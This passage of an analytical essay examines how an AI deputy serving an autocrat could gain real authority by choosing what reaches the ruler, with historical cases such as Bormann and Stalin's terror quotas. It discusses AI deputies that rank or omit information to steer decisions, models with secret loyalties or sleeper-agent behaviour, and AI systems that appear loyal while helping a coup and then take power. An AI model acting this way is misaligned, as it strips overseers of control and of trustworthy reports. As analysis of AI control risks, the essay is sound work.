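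Becoming informed raises the ruler's expected gain from *ekB* to *B*, an improvement of (1 − *ek*)*B*. With a minister who finds a site 60 percent of the time (*e* = 0.6) and whose favourites are worth half of *B* (*k* = 0.5), the improvement is 0.7*B*. With an AI deputy that always finds a site and whose favourites are worth 95 percent of *B*, it is 0.05*B*, so the ruler has one-fourteenth as much reason to investigate. A better deputy therefore makes more of the decisions, even if it doesn't try to.

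Overload has the same effect. In Aghion and Tirole's model, each extra subordinate makes it harder for the superior to learn about any one of them, so *E* falls and the superior accepts more proposals unread. Suppose a ruler makes 75 of the state's 10,000 decisions a day and leaves the rest to the deputy, with *k* = 0.95. If all the decisions matter equally, the ruler gets 95.04 percent of the best possible result, compared with 95 percent if the deputy makes every decision. The ruler's 75 decisions add much more if they are the ones with the highest stakes, or the ones the deputy would get wrong, but the deputy chooses which 75 the ruler sees.

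A superior also investigates less thoroughly when there is less time to act, so a deputy that works in seconds could leave the ruler with little choice but to agree.

In Aghion and Tirole's model, a firm should overload its managers somewhat, because subordinates put more effort into finding good projects when they expect their boss to overrule them less often. An AI deputy presumably needs no such encouragement, so the ruler could interfere as much as time allowed. Human subordinates whose aims differ from their superior's may also hide what they know so that the superior can't learn enough to overrule them, but an AI deputy without aims of its own would have no reason to do this.

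An uninformed superior isn't always powerless, either. If some proposals would do real harm and the subordinate can prove that a given one would not, the superior can refuse to approve it without that proof. But like the tests a ruler might write for an order, this protects only against harms that somebody thought to list.

### Hitler's gatekeeper

Martin Bormann, Adolf Hitler's private secretary, gained enormous power by controlling what reached Hitler and who could see him. By the mid-1930s he went everywhere with Hitler and gave him summaries of events and requests. Hitler rarely put orders in writing but gave them aloud or had Bormann pass them on, so Bormann handled information in both directions. As the war took up Hitler's attention, he left more and more domestic policy to Bormann. Albert Speer, the armaments minister, later said that Bormann controlled all domestic matters in practice.

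Aghion and Tirole suggest that one way to find out who has real authority is to see whom people court. Nazi leaders had good reason to court Bormann, because losing his favour meant losing access to Hitler.

The historian Mikael Nilsson argues that Bormann had the notes of Hitler's dinner conversation altered to help him win disputes with other leaders, and that Bormann was willing to pursue his campaign against the churches behind Hitler's back. Hitler wanted to put off that conflict until after the war. Yet Hitler trusted Bormann to the end, and in his will called him "my most faithful Party comrade".

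Bormann didn't always get his way. In 1941 the Catholic bishop of Münster condemned the killing of disabled people in public sermons, and Bormann wanted him hanged. Hitler decided that this would create a martyr and left the bishop alone. The sermons had attracted international attention, so Bormann could not have kept the matter from Hitler. In 1943 Hermann Göring, Joseph Goebbels and Speer together defeated a committee of Bormann and two others that was meant to centralize control of the war economy. Hitler had other powerful subordinates who could still reach him, but a ruler with a single AI deputy might have none.

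### Summaries, rankings and proposals

Early versions of such a deputy already exist. *Work Agents* (2026) describes Claude Duet, an experimental service introduced in October 2026 that checks a user's connected applications, prepares briefings and carries on with delegated tasks. It notifies the user when it finishes work or needs a decision, so it has to judge what warrants the user's attention.

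A ruler's deputy could influence a decision at three points. After an order to cut spending, it might report that every ministry had met its target without mentioning the border guards' fuel. It might include the fuel but rank it 300th on a list when the ruler reads only 75 items. Or it might raise the problem but propose only three of ten possible solutions. Choosing one of ten equally likely options takes about 3.3 bits of information, and choosing one of three takes about 1.6, so the deputy would have made slightly more than half of the choice before the ruler saw it.

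In some ways an AI deputy would be a much better gatekeeper than Bormann. It could keep a complete record of what it left out and answer a question about any of ten thousand reports within seconds. This makes it easier for the ruler to become informed, which raises *E*. But the ruler still has to think of the question and rely on the deputy for the answer.

There are four main views of how such a deputy would affect the attention bottleneck. The most optimistic is that the bottleneck disappears because the deputy knows what the ruler wants. The second is that it moves to stating goals and checking results, and the third is that it moves to the few people who configure, secure and audit the deputy. The fourth is that real authority passes to the AI and the ruler keeps only formal authority. More than one of these could be true of the same state.

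### Can a deputy know what the ruler wants?

*Avatar Intelligence* (2026) makes the optimistic case for ordinary users. It proposes personal agents that stay with someone over time, learn that person's judgement and take over more of their decisions. It suggests measuring progress by which decisions people can reliably delegate and how much effort they need to get results they endorse.

Researchers have tested part of this idea with "digital twins", AI models that use records about a real person to predict how that person would answer new questions. Peng, Gui and colleagues (2025), in *Digital Twins are Funhouse Mirrors*, ran 19 studies with 1,784 Americans who had answered more than 500 questions about themselves. The twins' answers had an average correlation of only 0.20 with the real people's, about the same as the correlation between height and intelligence.

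A newer model with richer records did better. For *AI Simulations Grounded in Rich Self-Reports Increase Accuracy and Reduce Distortion* (2024), Park, Zou and colleagues interviewed 1,052 American adults for about two hours each and also gave them surveys and economic games with real money. The study's current version uses Claude Opus 5.5, a model from 2026. Detailed records clearly improved the model's predictions of survey answers and personality traits, but not of choices in the games, where it predicted more rational behavior than people showed.

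The closest evidence to a leader's judgement comes from Graham, Harvey and Jha's *CFOs Meet LLMs* (2026). They asked GPT-5.4 to predict how optimistic particular companies' chief financial officers had said they were about the American economy, using 6,075 survey responses from 2002 to 2025.

| Study | What the model predicted | With general information | With personal records |
|---|---|---|---|
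| Peng and colleagues | Answers in 19 new studies (closeness to the real answer) | 74.6% | 74.8% |
| Park and colleagues | Answers to a social survey (exact matches) | 60.4% | 72.8% |
| Park and colleagues | Choices in economic games (average error, lower is better) | 0.27 | 0.29 |
| Graham and colleagues | Finance chiefs' optimism (share of variation explained) | 10% | 38% |

The rows use different measures, so only the change within each row is informative. High scores can also mislead. Random answers would have scored 62.9 percent on Peng and colleagues' measure, and always giving the most common answer would have scored 59.3 percent on Park and colleagues'. *Large Language Models as Digital Twins* (2026), which tested predictions of personality from people's writing, warns that a model can have a low average error by staying close to what most people would say.

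A ruler's years of orders, speeches and letters should help, since they would provide far more material than these volunteers did. For finance chiefs with more than three earlier answers on record, GPT-5.4 explained 49 percent of the variation in optimism. But additional records may help less and less. Kinzinger and Hartmann (2026), in *Synthetic Personalities*, built twins of 500 members of a long-running German survey and tested them on 183 questions. The best correlation was 0.59, and most of the benefit came from the most informative three-quarters of the material. Organizing the records better makes little difference. Ye, Deng and Candogan (2026), in *Structuring Survey Histories for LLM Digital Twins*, sorted each person's answers into background, ways of deciding, and values, and gained only about 1.2 percentage points, mostly from the section on values.

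Few of these tests involve political decisions. One exception, *Large Language Models and Augmented Democracy* (Gudiño-Rosero, 2026), used language models to predict which policies Brazilians had chosen from pairs drawn from the two main candidates' programmes in 2022. Even models that are now old predicted these choices better than the assumption that left-wing voters always chose the left-wing candidate's policies and right-wing voters the other's. So a model can learn something about a person's politics beyond which side they are on. A ruler's decisions are harder to predict because they often concern situations that have never arisen before.

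An AI can also know a lot about a person and still serve them badly. In *Et Tu, Brute?* (2026), an AI agent searched for a flight for a user, with instructions to act in the user's best interest. Without personal information, it recommended a $91 economy ticket. After finding three emails about finance in the user's inbox, it concluded that the user would pay more and recommended a $601 business-class ticket. A deputy that read everything a ruler wrote could likewise draw conclusions the ruler never intended.

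### Wishes that do not exist yet

When Park and colleagues asked their participants the same survey questions again two weeks later, only 79.5 percent of the answers matched. A deputy that predicted a ruler's decisions as well as Claude Opus 5.5 predicted those answers would differ from the ruler on about 2,700 of 10,000 matters a day. But a ruler as changeable as the participants would decide about 2,050 of them differently if asked again two weeks later. Many of a state's decisions are more routine than survey questions, so both numbers could be much lower in practice.

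Some of the changed answers were probably careless mistakes, but others may reflect views that people had never settled. The consumer-choice research that Ye and colleagues drew on for their profiles suggests that people often form a preference only when they have to choose. Stalin seems to have done this in December 1947, when Voznesensky persuaded him to enlarge the investment plan. If someone had asked a deputy beforehand what Stalin wanted, the deputy would have had good reason to give the original figure.

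If the ruler's choice depends on which arguments come up, the deputy can influence it by selecting which ones to present. A high rate of agreement between the two is then weak evidence that the deputy understands the ruler, because the deputy could have shaped the ruler's view instead of predicting it.

*Work Agents* suggests testing an agent on situations it has not seen, and measuring how often it agrees with a particular person separately from the quality of its work. A ruler could do this by deciding 100 cases before looking at the deputy's recommendations, then comparing the two sets of answers. This would be a good test for cases like those in the sample, but it wouldn't show what the ruler would think about a war that nobody has yet imagined.

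### Stating goals and checking results

*What to Delegate, What to Preserve* (2026) surveyed 289 American adults about 45 tasks from everyday life and work. Their preferences varied a lot between tasks, but in their written answers they tended to favour letting AI do much of a task while they kept oversight, approval or the final decision. These roles give people formal authority, but whether they also give them real authority depends on how much they learn before approving.

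This arrangement works best for a ruler when the result is as easy to check as the proofs described earlier. When success is a matter of taste, Tomašev and colleagues write, a person usually has to specify the values and give feedback over several rounds. A ruler who spent an hour a week on each goal could follow 44 goals, the same as the number of AI deputies estimated earlier. The ruler's time would still impose a limit, but on goals instead of subordinates.

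The ruler could save time by letting the deputy act first and stepping in only when the loss looked large. Aghion and Tirole call this contingent delegation and compare it to a legislature that leaves decisions to a president but can impeach. Contingent delegation, like interrupting an AI agent, works best when someone can undo the damage.

A ruler's bad goals are a separate danger. Tomašev and colleagues warn that an AI agent may be reluctant to challenge a request because its training favours flattery and following instructions. Such agents might have helped Mao pursue his grain targets efficiently rather than challenge them.

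A ruler who checks results also needs information that doesn't come from the deputy. Separate sources and rival checkers can supply it, but somebody has to run them.

### The people who look after the deputy

A ruler with an AI deputy would still depend on the people who build, guard and repair it. The table lists the main tasks and how far AI could take them over.

| Task | Could AI do it? |
|---|---|
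| Training and updating the deputy | Probably most of the technical work, though someone has to choose which behaviour to reward |
| Setting the rules for what reaches the ruler | AI can draft them, but if the deputy drafts its own, the ruler can judge them only by what gets through |
| Guarding the deputy against tampering | AI can watch for intruders, but someone has to be able to authorize a legitimate change |
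| Searching for hidden loyalties | AI can examine code and training data quickly, but an auditor from the same team may have the same hidden loyalty |
| Confirming that an order came from the ruler | Machines can check codes and fingerprints, but a lost code or a ruler with a stroke calls for judgement |
| Maintaining chips, power and buildings | Only with much better robots |
| Collecting facts independently of the deputy | Satellites and sensors can do some of it, if someone other than the deputy controls them |
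| Deciding when to replace the deputy | AI can run tests, but the ruler has to decide whether to believe them |

AI could take over a large part of every task in the table, so the number of people might become very small, but it is harder to see how it could reach zero. An AI auditor can check the deputy and a second auditor can check the first auditor, but the ruler eventually has to trust one of them without checking. The ruler could try to audit the deputy personally. Ten hours a week of study and inspection would take about 500 hours a year, nearly a quarter of the ruler's 2,200 hours for decisions, and might still not be enough.

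Forethought's recommendations would take a lot of skilled work to carry out. It wants developers to search models, training data and code for secret loyalties, and to build security that even their own senior executives could not bypass. Researchers have already built AI "sleeper agents" that hide their aims until they can act on them. Forethought expects secret loyalties to be very hard to detect, especially for overseers with weaker technology than the developer's.

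One ruler can direct five technicians. But a technician who secretly changed the ranking rules could influence more decisions than Bormann did, and a ruler who could not read the code would be like Aghion and Tirole's uninformed superior. Requiring two technicians to approve every change would help unless they colluded.

A ruler with public support can find more people to check the AI. An elected leader can draw on universities, courts, journalists and rival companies. Someone who uses AI to take or keep power against public opposition can't easily turn to them, because most of the people able to check the AI would oppose its purpose. That ruler needs auditors who are both expert and loyal, and may find hardly any, so he or she has to take the AI more on trust.

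### When the AI has the real authority

On Aghion and Tirole's account, an AI deputy has real authority over every matter on which it is informed and the ruler is not, even if it neither wants power nor deceives anyone.

This matters little when the ruler's goal determines the answer, as the target temperature did for Ashby's thermostat. But an order to cut spending without weakening the army allows thousands of budgets. The deputy has to choose one, and where the ruler has no opinion, the deputy's choice will depend on its training.

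A deputy with hidden aims would be far more dangerous. Forethought warns that people might attempt a coup with AI systems that only appear to share their goals. The coup could succeed for a while, until the systems took power for themselves.

After such a coup, even a disloyal AI system might leave a human in office for years, for instance because foreign governments preferred to deal with one. Some people find a successful coup reassuring because they think AI systems that could have kept the country, but handed it to the person giving the orders, were probably loyal. However, the ruler would see obedience in both cases. A random sample of decisions would probably miss a deputy that behaved well until a single decision was worth betraying the ruler for.

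## Holding power by force and governing a country

A ruler who leaves most decisions to an AI deputy might still be almost impossible to remove from office, because staying in power may take far less of the ruler's attention than governing the country. A ruler can order troops to seal off a capital in one sentence, but keeping the same city supplied with food, water and electricity takes a great many decisions every day, most of which depend on local facts.

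### Two kinds of state power

*The autonomous power of the state* (Mann, 1984) draws a similar contrast in sociology between despotic and infrastructural power. Despotic power is the range of actions that a state's leaders can take without routinely negotiating with groups outside the state. Infrastructural power is the state's capacity to reach into society and carry out decisions throughout its territory. Mann's example of a despot is the Red Queen, who can have anyone beheaded on a whim, provided the victim is at hand. In most historical empires, people who stayed out of the ruler's sight were fairly safe. A modern democracy cannot behead its critics, but it can tax everyone's income at source, which no state could do before about 1850.

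The two kinds of power vary separately, which gives four types of state:

| | Low infrastructural power | High infrastructural power |
|---|---|---|
| **Low despotic power** | Feudal, such as medieval European kingdoms | Bureaucratic, such as modern capitalist democracies |
| **High despotic power** | Imperial, such as ancient Egypt and Rome | Authoritarian, such as Nazi Germany and the Soviet Union |

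Mann thought that the Nazi and Soviet states probably lost some infrastructural power in exchange for their despotic power. Neither mobilized its society in the Second World War as fully as Britain, whose leaders had to negotiate.

Both terms describe the state, so neither measures how much one ruler decides personally. Mann's account of armies is more relevant to a ruler's attention. An army can control people's everyday behaviour only near its bases and supply routes. Over a much larger area, it can enforce a few broad demands, such as paying tribute and not rebelling, by threatening to send an expedition against anyone who refuses. A ruler can keep a short list of demands in mind, but controlling everyday behaviour requires a view on how people should behave every day.

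### The Great Terror: quotas, albums and lists

In 1937 and 1938, Stalin's security police, the NKVD, carried out mass arrests and executions known as the Great Terror. The largest operation, under Order No. 00447, targeted former kulaks (peasants the state had classed as rich), criminals and other supposed enemies. Stalin did not choose most of the victims. In early July 1937 he told regional officials to register the people they considered hostile, and by the end of the month the Politburo had approved quotas based on their figures. The regions were to shoot 75,950 people and send 193,000 to camps or prisons. In each region a panel of three, usually the police chief, the party secretary and the prosecutor, passed the sentences.

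The panels eventually condemned 767,397 people, 386,798 of them to death, according to *The Great Terror*, a chapter of Jansen and Petrov's biography of the police chief Nikolai Yezhov. Gregory's *Lenin's Brain* attributes 681,000 executions to this order, but that appears to be the total for the whole Terror.

The panels sentenced about five times as many people to death as the first quotas allowed, mostly with Moscow's permission. Regional chiefs asked for higher quotas, and the Politburo added about 184,000 places. Yezhov approved some 300,000 more, probably on Stalin's instructions. Omsk began with a quota of 1,000 executions. By December 1937 its panel had condemned 11,050 people to death, and the police chief asked Moscow for permission to exceed the latest limit by 50.

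Historians disagree about how closely the regions kept to these limits. An article from the Hoover Institution says officials forgot them, while Jansen and Petrov find that most regions followed them strictly. Karelia was an exception. According to The Dmitriev Affair's *The Great Terror in Karelia*, its panel used up a quota of 300 executions on 5 September 1937, then kept passing death sentences for about a month while its requests for a higher quota went unanswered.

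Even where officials obeyed, the quotas gave Stalin control over the number of victims but very little over who they were. He wanted to remove people who might help an invader, but nobody seriously checked whether the victims would have done so. Yezhov told his regional chiefs that an extra thousand deaths would not matter much. Regional departments competed over their totals, and one officer recalled the delight in Western Siberia at reaching second place in the country. Arrest totals, like grain harvests, were easy to report, but Stalin could learn little from either about whether his policy was working.

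The NKVD's separate operations against Poles, Germans and other minorities had no quotas, and Moscow tried to approve every sentence. Every ten days, regional officials sent albums of short case summaries to Moscow, where Yezhov or his deputy reviewed them with the chief prosecutor. Some cases waited months for an answer. In September 1938 the Politburo gave up and let regional panels decide. By mid-November, officials had condemned 247,157 people to death and 88,356 to camps or prison in these operations. Reviewing acts of coercion can therefore overwhelm an approver, just as reviewing requests from AI agents can, even when each case is only a few lines long.

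Stalin kept a smaller group of cases for himself and his closest colleagues. Rachinsky (2019), in *"The Lists" of Extrajudicial Convictions in the Period 1937-1938*, counts 43,634 people on lists that the NKVD sent them for approval, equal to about 4 percent of the 1.1 million whom the mass operations condemned. Stalin's signature survives on 357 of the 383 known lists from 1936 to 1938.

One minute for each name would have taken Stalin about 727 hours, nearly as long as he spent with office visitors in the whole of 1937. He can hardly have given them that much thought. For everyone except foreigners, the lists gave only names, sorted by the punishment a commission had already proposed. Still, the lists contain many handwritten changes, including altered punishments, crossed-out names and the word "wait" beside other names. Many of the people listed were senior officials, and Stalin had ordered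 many of their arrests himself, so he probably looked for names he knew and passed over the rest.

The need for Stalin's approval could also cause delays. In August 1938 a travelling court sentenced the people on a list from Stalingrad before he had seen it. Their executions had to wait about a month, until he and two colleagues signed.

### Two orders to stop

Stalin ended the mass operations with much less effort. Gregory and Harrison write that he did it with a single memorandum, while *Fall*, a later chapter of the Yezhov biography, describes three documents. A directive suspended the panels on 15 November 1938. Two days later, a resolution that a commission had spent weeks preparing abolished them. On 26 November Lavrenty Beria, the new police chief, sent instructions for carrying out the resolution.

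According to Gregory's *Russia's Re-Stalinization*, the NKVD had been killing an average of 1,400 people a day. The order ended the killings within days, though not everywhere at once. In Crimea the police shot another 770 people on 28 and 29 November, and Beria's men arrested the regional chief in December.

The January 1931 order to end the hunt for "wreckers" in the factories had worked far less well. The next month a director in Rostov complained that the regional party had installed its own managers in the factory and handed the old ones to the police and the courts. Moscow censured the Rostov party in March. In May and June the Politburo had to promise one accused director normal working conditions and promise that the police in the North Caucasus would stop interrogating specialists.

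The Central Committee then called a special meeting on the harassment, and new laws required a ministry's consent before anyone could arrest a factory director. In August the committee had to dismiss a local party leader who was still replacing managers. According to Gregory, the country's leaders had to keep dealing with such cases for more than two years after the halt.

The difference probably lies in what each order required people to judge. In 1938 the panels had to stop sentencing anyone, so a panel that went on meeting was plainly disobeying. In 1931 officials were supposed to stop harassing honest managers but still catch real saboteurs, so they could always claim that a manager they harassed was a saboteur. Local party bosses also gained power over the factories by continuing the harassment. By 1938 Stalin had stronger control over the police and was more feared, so the wording of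 the orders cannot explain everything.

### What a ruler would decide about AI police and soldiers

Seizing power may take even fewer commands than keeping it. Forethought points out that past coups have succeeded with only a few battalions, when those battalions could keep other forces from intervening. Someone who controlled a small part of an army's robots and drones might therefore need to give only a few orders.

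Afterwards, an order to stop shooting could reach every machine at once, so killings like those in Crimea need not follow. An order like the one from 1931 would still be hard to apply, because the machines would have to distinguish a saboteur from an unlucky manager.

Standing orders could cover a large part of the work, but some cases would still call for the ruler's judgement:

| Task | What a standing order could cover | A case that might need the ruler |
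|---|---|---|
| Guarding power stations and data centres | Stop anyone without a valid pass | A loyal regiment arrives to help, but its codes are out of date |
| Watching the army | Report any troop movement that nobody ordered | A popular general criticizes a war but may not be plotting |
| Controlling protests | Keep crowds away from government buildings without shooting | The crowd includes the families of the ruler's own officials |
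| Making arrests | Arrest anyone who attacks a guard | A well-known bishop condemns the government |

Such cases might be rare, and a ruler with time for 75 decisions a day could handle many of them. Searching a whole population for hidden opponents would take much more time. Suppose a country has 50 million adults, of whom 5,000 are plotting against the ruler. An AI system detects 99 percent of the plotters and wrongly flags only one innocent person in a thousand. It would flag about 4,950 plotters and 50,000 innocent people. The ruler would need about 4,600 hours to spend five minutes on each case, which is more than two years' work at the 2,200 hours a year estimated earlier for decisions.

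A ruler who didn't care about the innocent could arrest everyone on the list, as Yezhov more or less did. At first this would take none of the ruler's attention. But the 50,000 might include engineers who keep the power stations running, or relatives of the ruler's technicians. Arresting them would create new problems, some of which only the ruler could settle. AI could also investigate each suspect further and shorten the list, but whoever set the standard of proof would then decide most of the cases.

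AI could also remove the limit that Mann described, because cameras and drones can watch people far from any barracks. The ruler could then use force to control everyday behaviour throughout the country, and would need rules for it. In June 1940 Stalin made it a crime to be absent from work for twenty minutes without permission. Gregory and Harrison report that judges were reluctant to convict people for this, and that Stalin had to intervene personally to make them. AI judges would not need that pressure, but they would still have to decide what to do about a surgeon who was late because a tram broke down. The ruler would have to write an exception for such cases or let the judges make one.

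### Whether a ruler has to govern well

A ruler may not care whether public services work. Many autocrats have governed terribly and died in office, so a ruler might be able to keep power by controlling the weapons and neglecting the rest.

Some autocracies have held power for decades despite governing badly. Levitsky and Way (2022), in *A Theory of Revolutionary Durability*, find that 71 percent of autocracies born in revolutions lasted at least thirty years, compared with 19 percent of others, though they count only twenty revolutionary autocracies since 1900. *Social Revolution and Authoritarian Durability* (2020) notes that regimes in Russia, China, Cuba and Vietnam survived poor economic performance and large policy failures, and attributes this to their cohesive ruling parties and loyal security forces. A ruler with loyal machines might have the equivalent of those security forces without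 needing a party.

The famine of 1932 and 1933, the worst Soviet failure, killed between 5.5 and 6.5 million people, yet Stalin remained in power for another twenty years.

Armed force depends on a working state. Slater and Fenner (2011), in *State Power and Staying Power*, argue that the state is an authoritarian regime's most powerful weapon. It coerces rivals, collects the revenue that pays the police, and registers citizens so that the police can find the people they are looking for.

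Machines would need more support than soldiers in some respects. Conscripts on patrol can live for a while on bread and whatever food they can steal, while a drone needs electricity, spare parts and a communications network, and the AI that directs it needs chips and cooling. If a drought shuts down a hydroelectric dam, someone has to decide whether the remaining power goes to the surveillance system, the hospitals or the factory that makes spare parts. A ruler who always put surveillance first might run out of parts.

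Coercion is also an expensive way to get work done. Guards and punishments failed to make prisoners in the Soviet labour camps productive, so camp managers increasingly paid them or offered early release. By 1950 the camps needed one guard for every ten prisoners, and officials had concluded that the camps produced no surplus. In the late 1940s officials proposed releasing all but the most dangerous prisoners, but Stalin refused. Within three months of his death, Beria freed one and a half million people.

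### The danger of revolt

A neglected population may also rebel. Stalin feared this enough to spend a lot of time on retail supply and prices. Gregory and Harrison describe how the Politburo set retail prices and decided where new stores would open, and how Stalin personally ordered consumer goods sent to cities where productivity was falling. The police reported strikes, anti-Soviet remarks and factory graffiti to him.

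Gregory and Harrison explain this with a simple model. The state's surplus is

*Q*(*E*) − *W*,

where *W* is the value of the goods that workers receive, *E* is their total effort and *Q* is what they produce. Workers do their best at a wage they consider fair. As *W* falls below that level they work less, and at some lower level they stop working or revolt. The largest surplus lies between these two points.

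Underpaying workers is worse for the ruler than overpaying them by the same amount. Overpaying reduces the surplus, but the workers' extra effort makes up for part of the loss. Underpaying loses more output and may start a rebellion. Stalin did not know exactly how low pay could fall before it became dangerous, so he kept watching. Gregory and Harrison interpret the Politburo's investment cuts in 1933 and 1937 as a precaution.

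This gave workers some protection because Stalin needed their labour. People whose labour he needed less had less protection. During the famine, for example, the state sent food to peasants who could still work in the fields and denied it to those already in hospital from hunger.

AI workers would weaken even this protection. Their effort does not depend on a fair wage, and Forethought expects that replacing people with AI could make strikes ineffective. People might still riot or sabotage power lines, so a ruler would have some reason to feed them. But the threat of revolt gives a ruler less reason to govern well when the ruler does not need people's work or military service.

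### If AI runs the economy too

A single ruler could solve the problem of supplies and repairs by having AI agents run the power stations, farms and factories as well as the police, without having to think about any of them. This is plausible for much of the economy, because results such as electricity and spare parts can be counted. The AI could also keep the population fed and quiet, perhaps better than Stalin's government did.

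The ruler would then have enormous despotic power and a state with enormous infrastructural power, but would personally use very little of that infrastructural power. Agents would decide which towns grew, which mines closed and what children learned. The ruler could overturn any of these decisions, but only after hearing about it. The ruler's control over the country would resemble the looser kind of military control that Mann described, in which an empire demands tribute and obedience from a distant province but leaves it to run itself.

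Many rulers might be content with that, particularly those who mainly want safety, wealth and the removal of their enemies. It would disappoint a ruler like Stalin, who wanted to decide how the country industrialized and who got each truck.

It could also make the ruler dependent on the agents. According to Mann, states are independent partly because they do necessary work that other groups are not organized to do. Landowners or generals may set up a government to serve them, then find that they cannot easily control it because they cannot do its job. A ruler who had dismissed the officials and engineers, and had never learned how the agents ran the economy, would be in much the same position, able to order the agents to stop but at the risk of cutting off the electricity.
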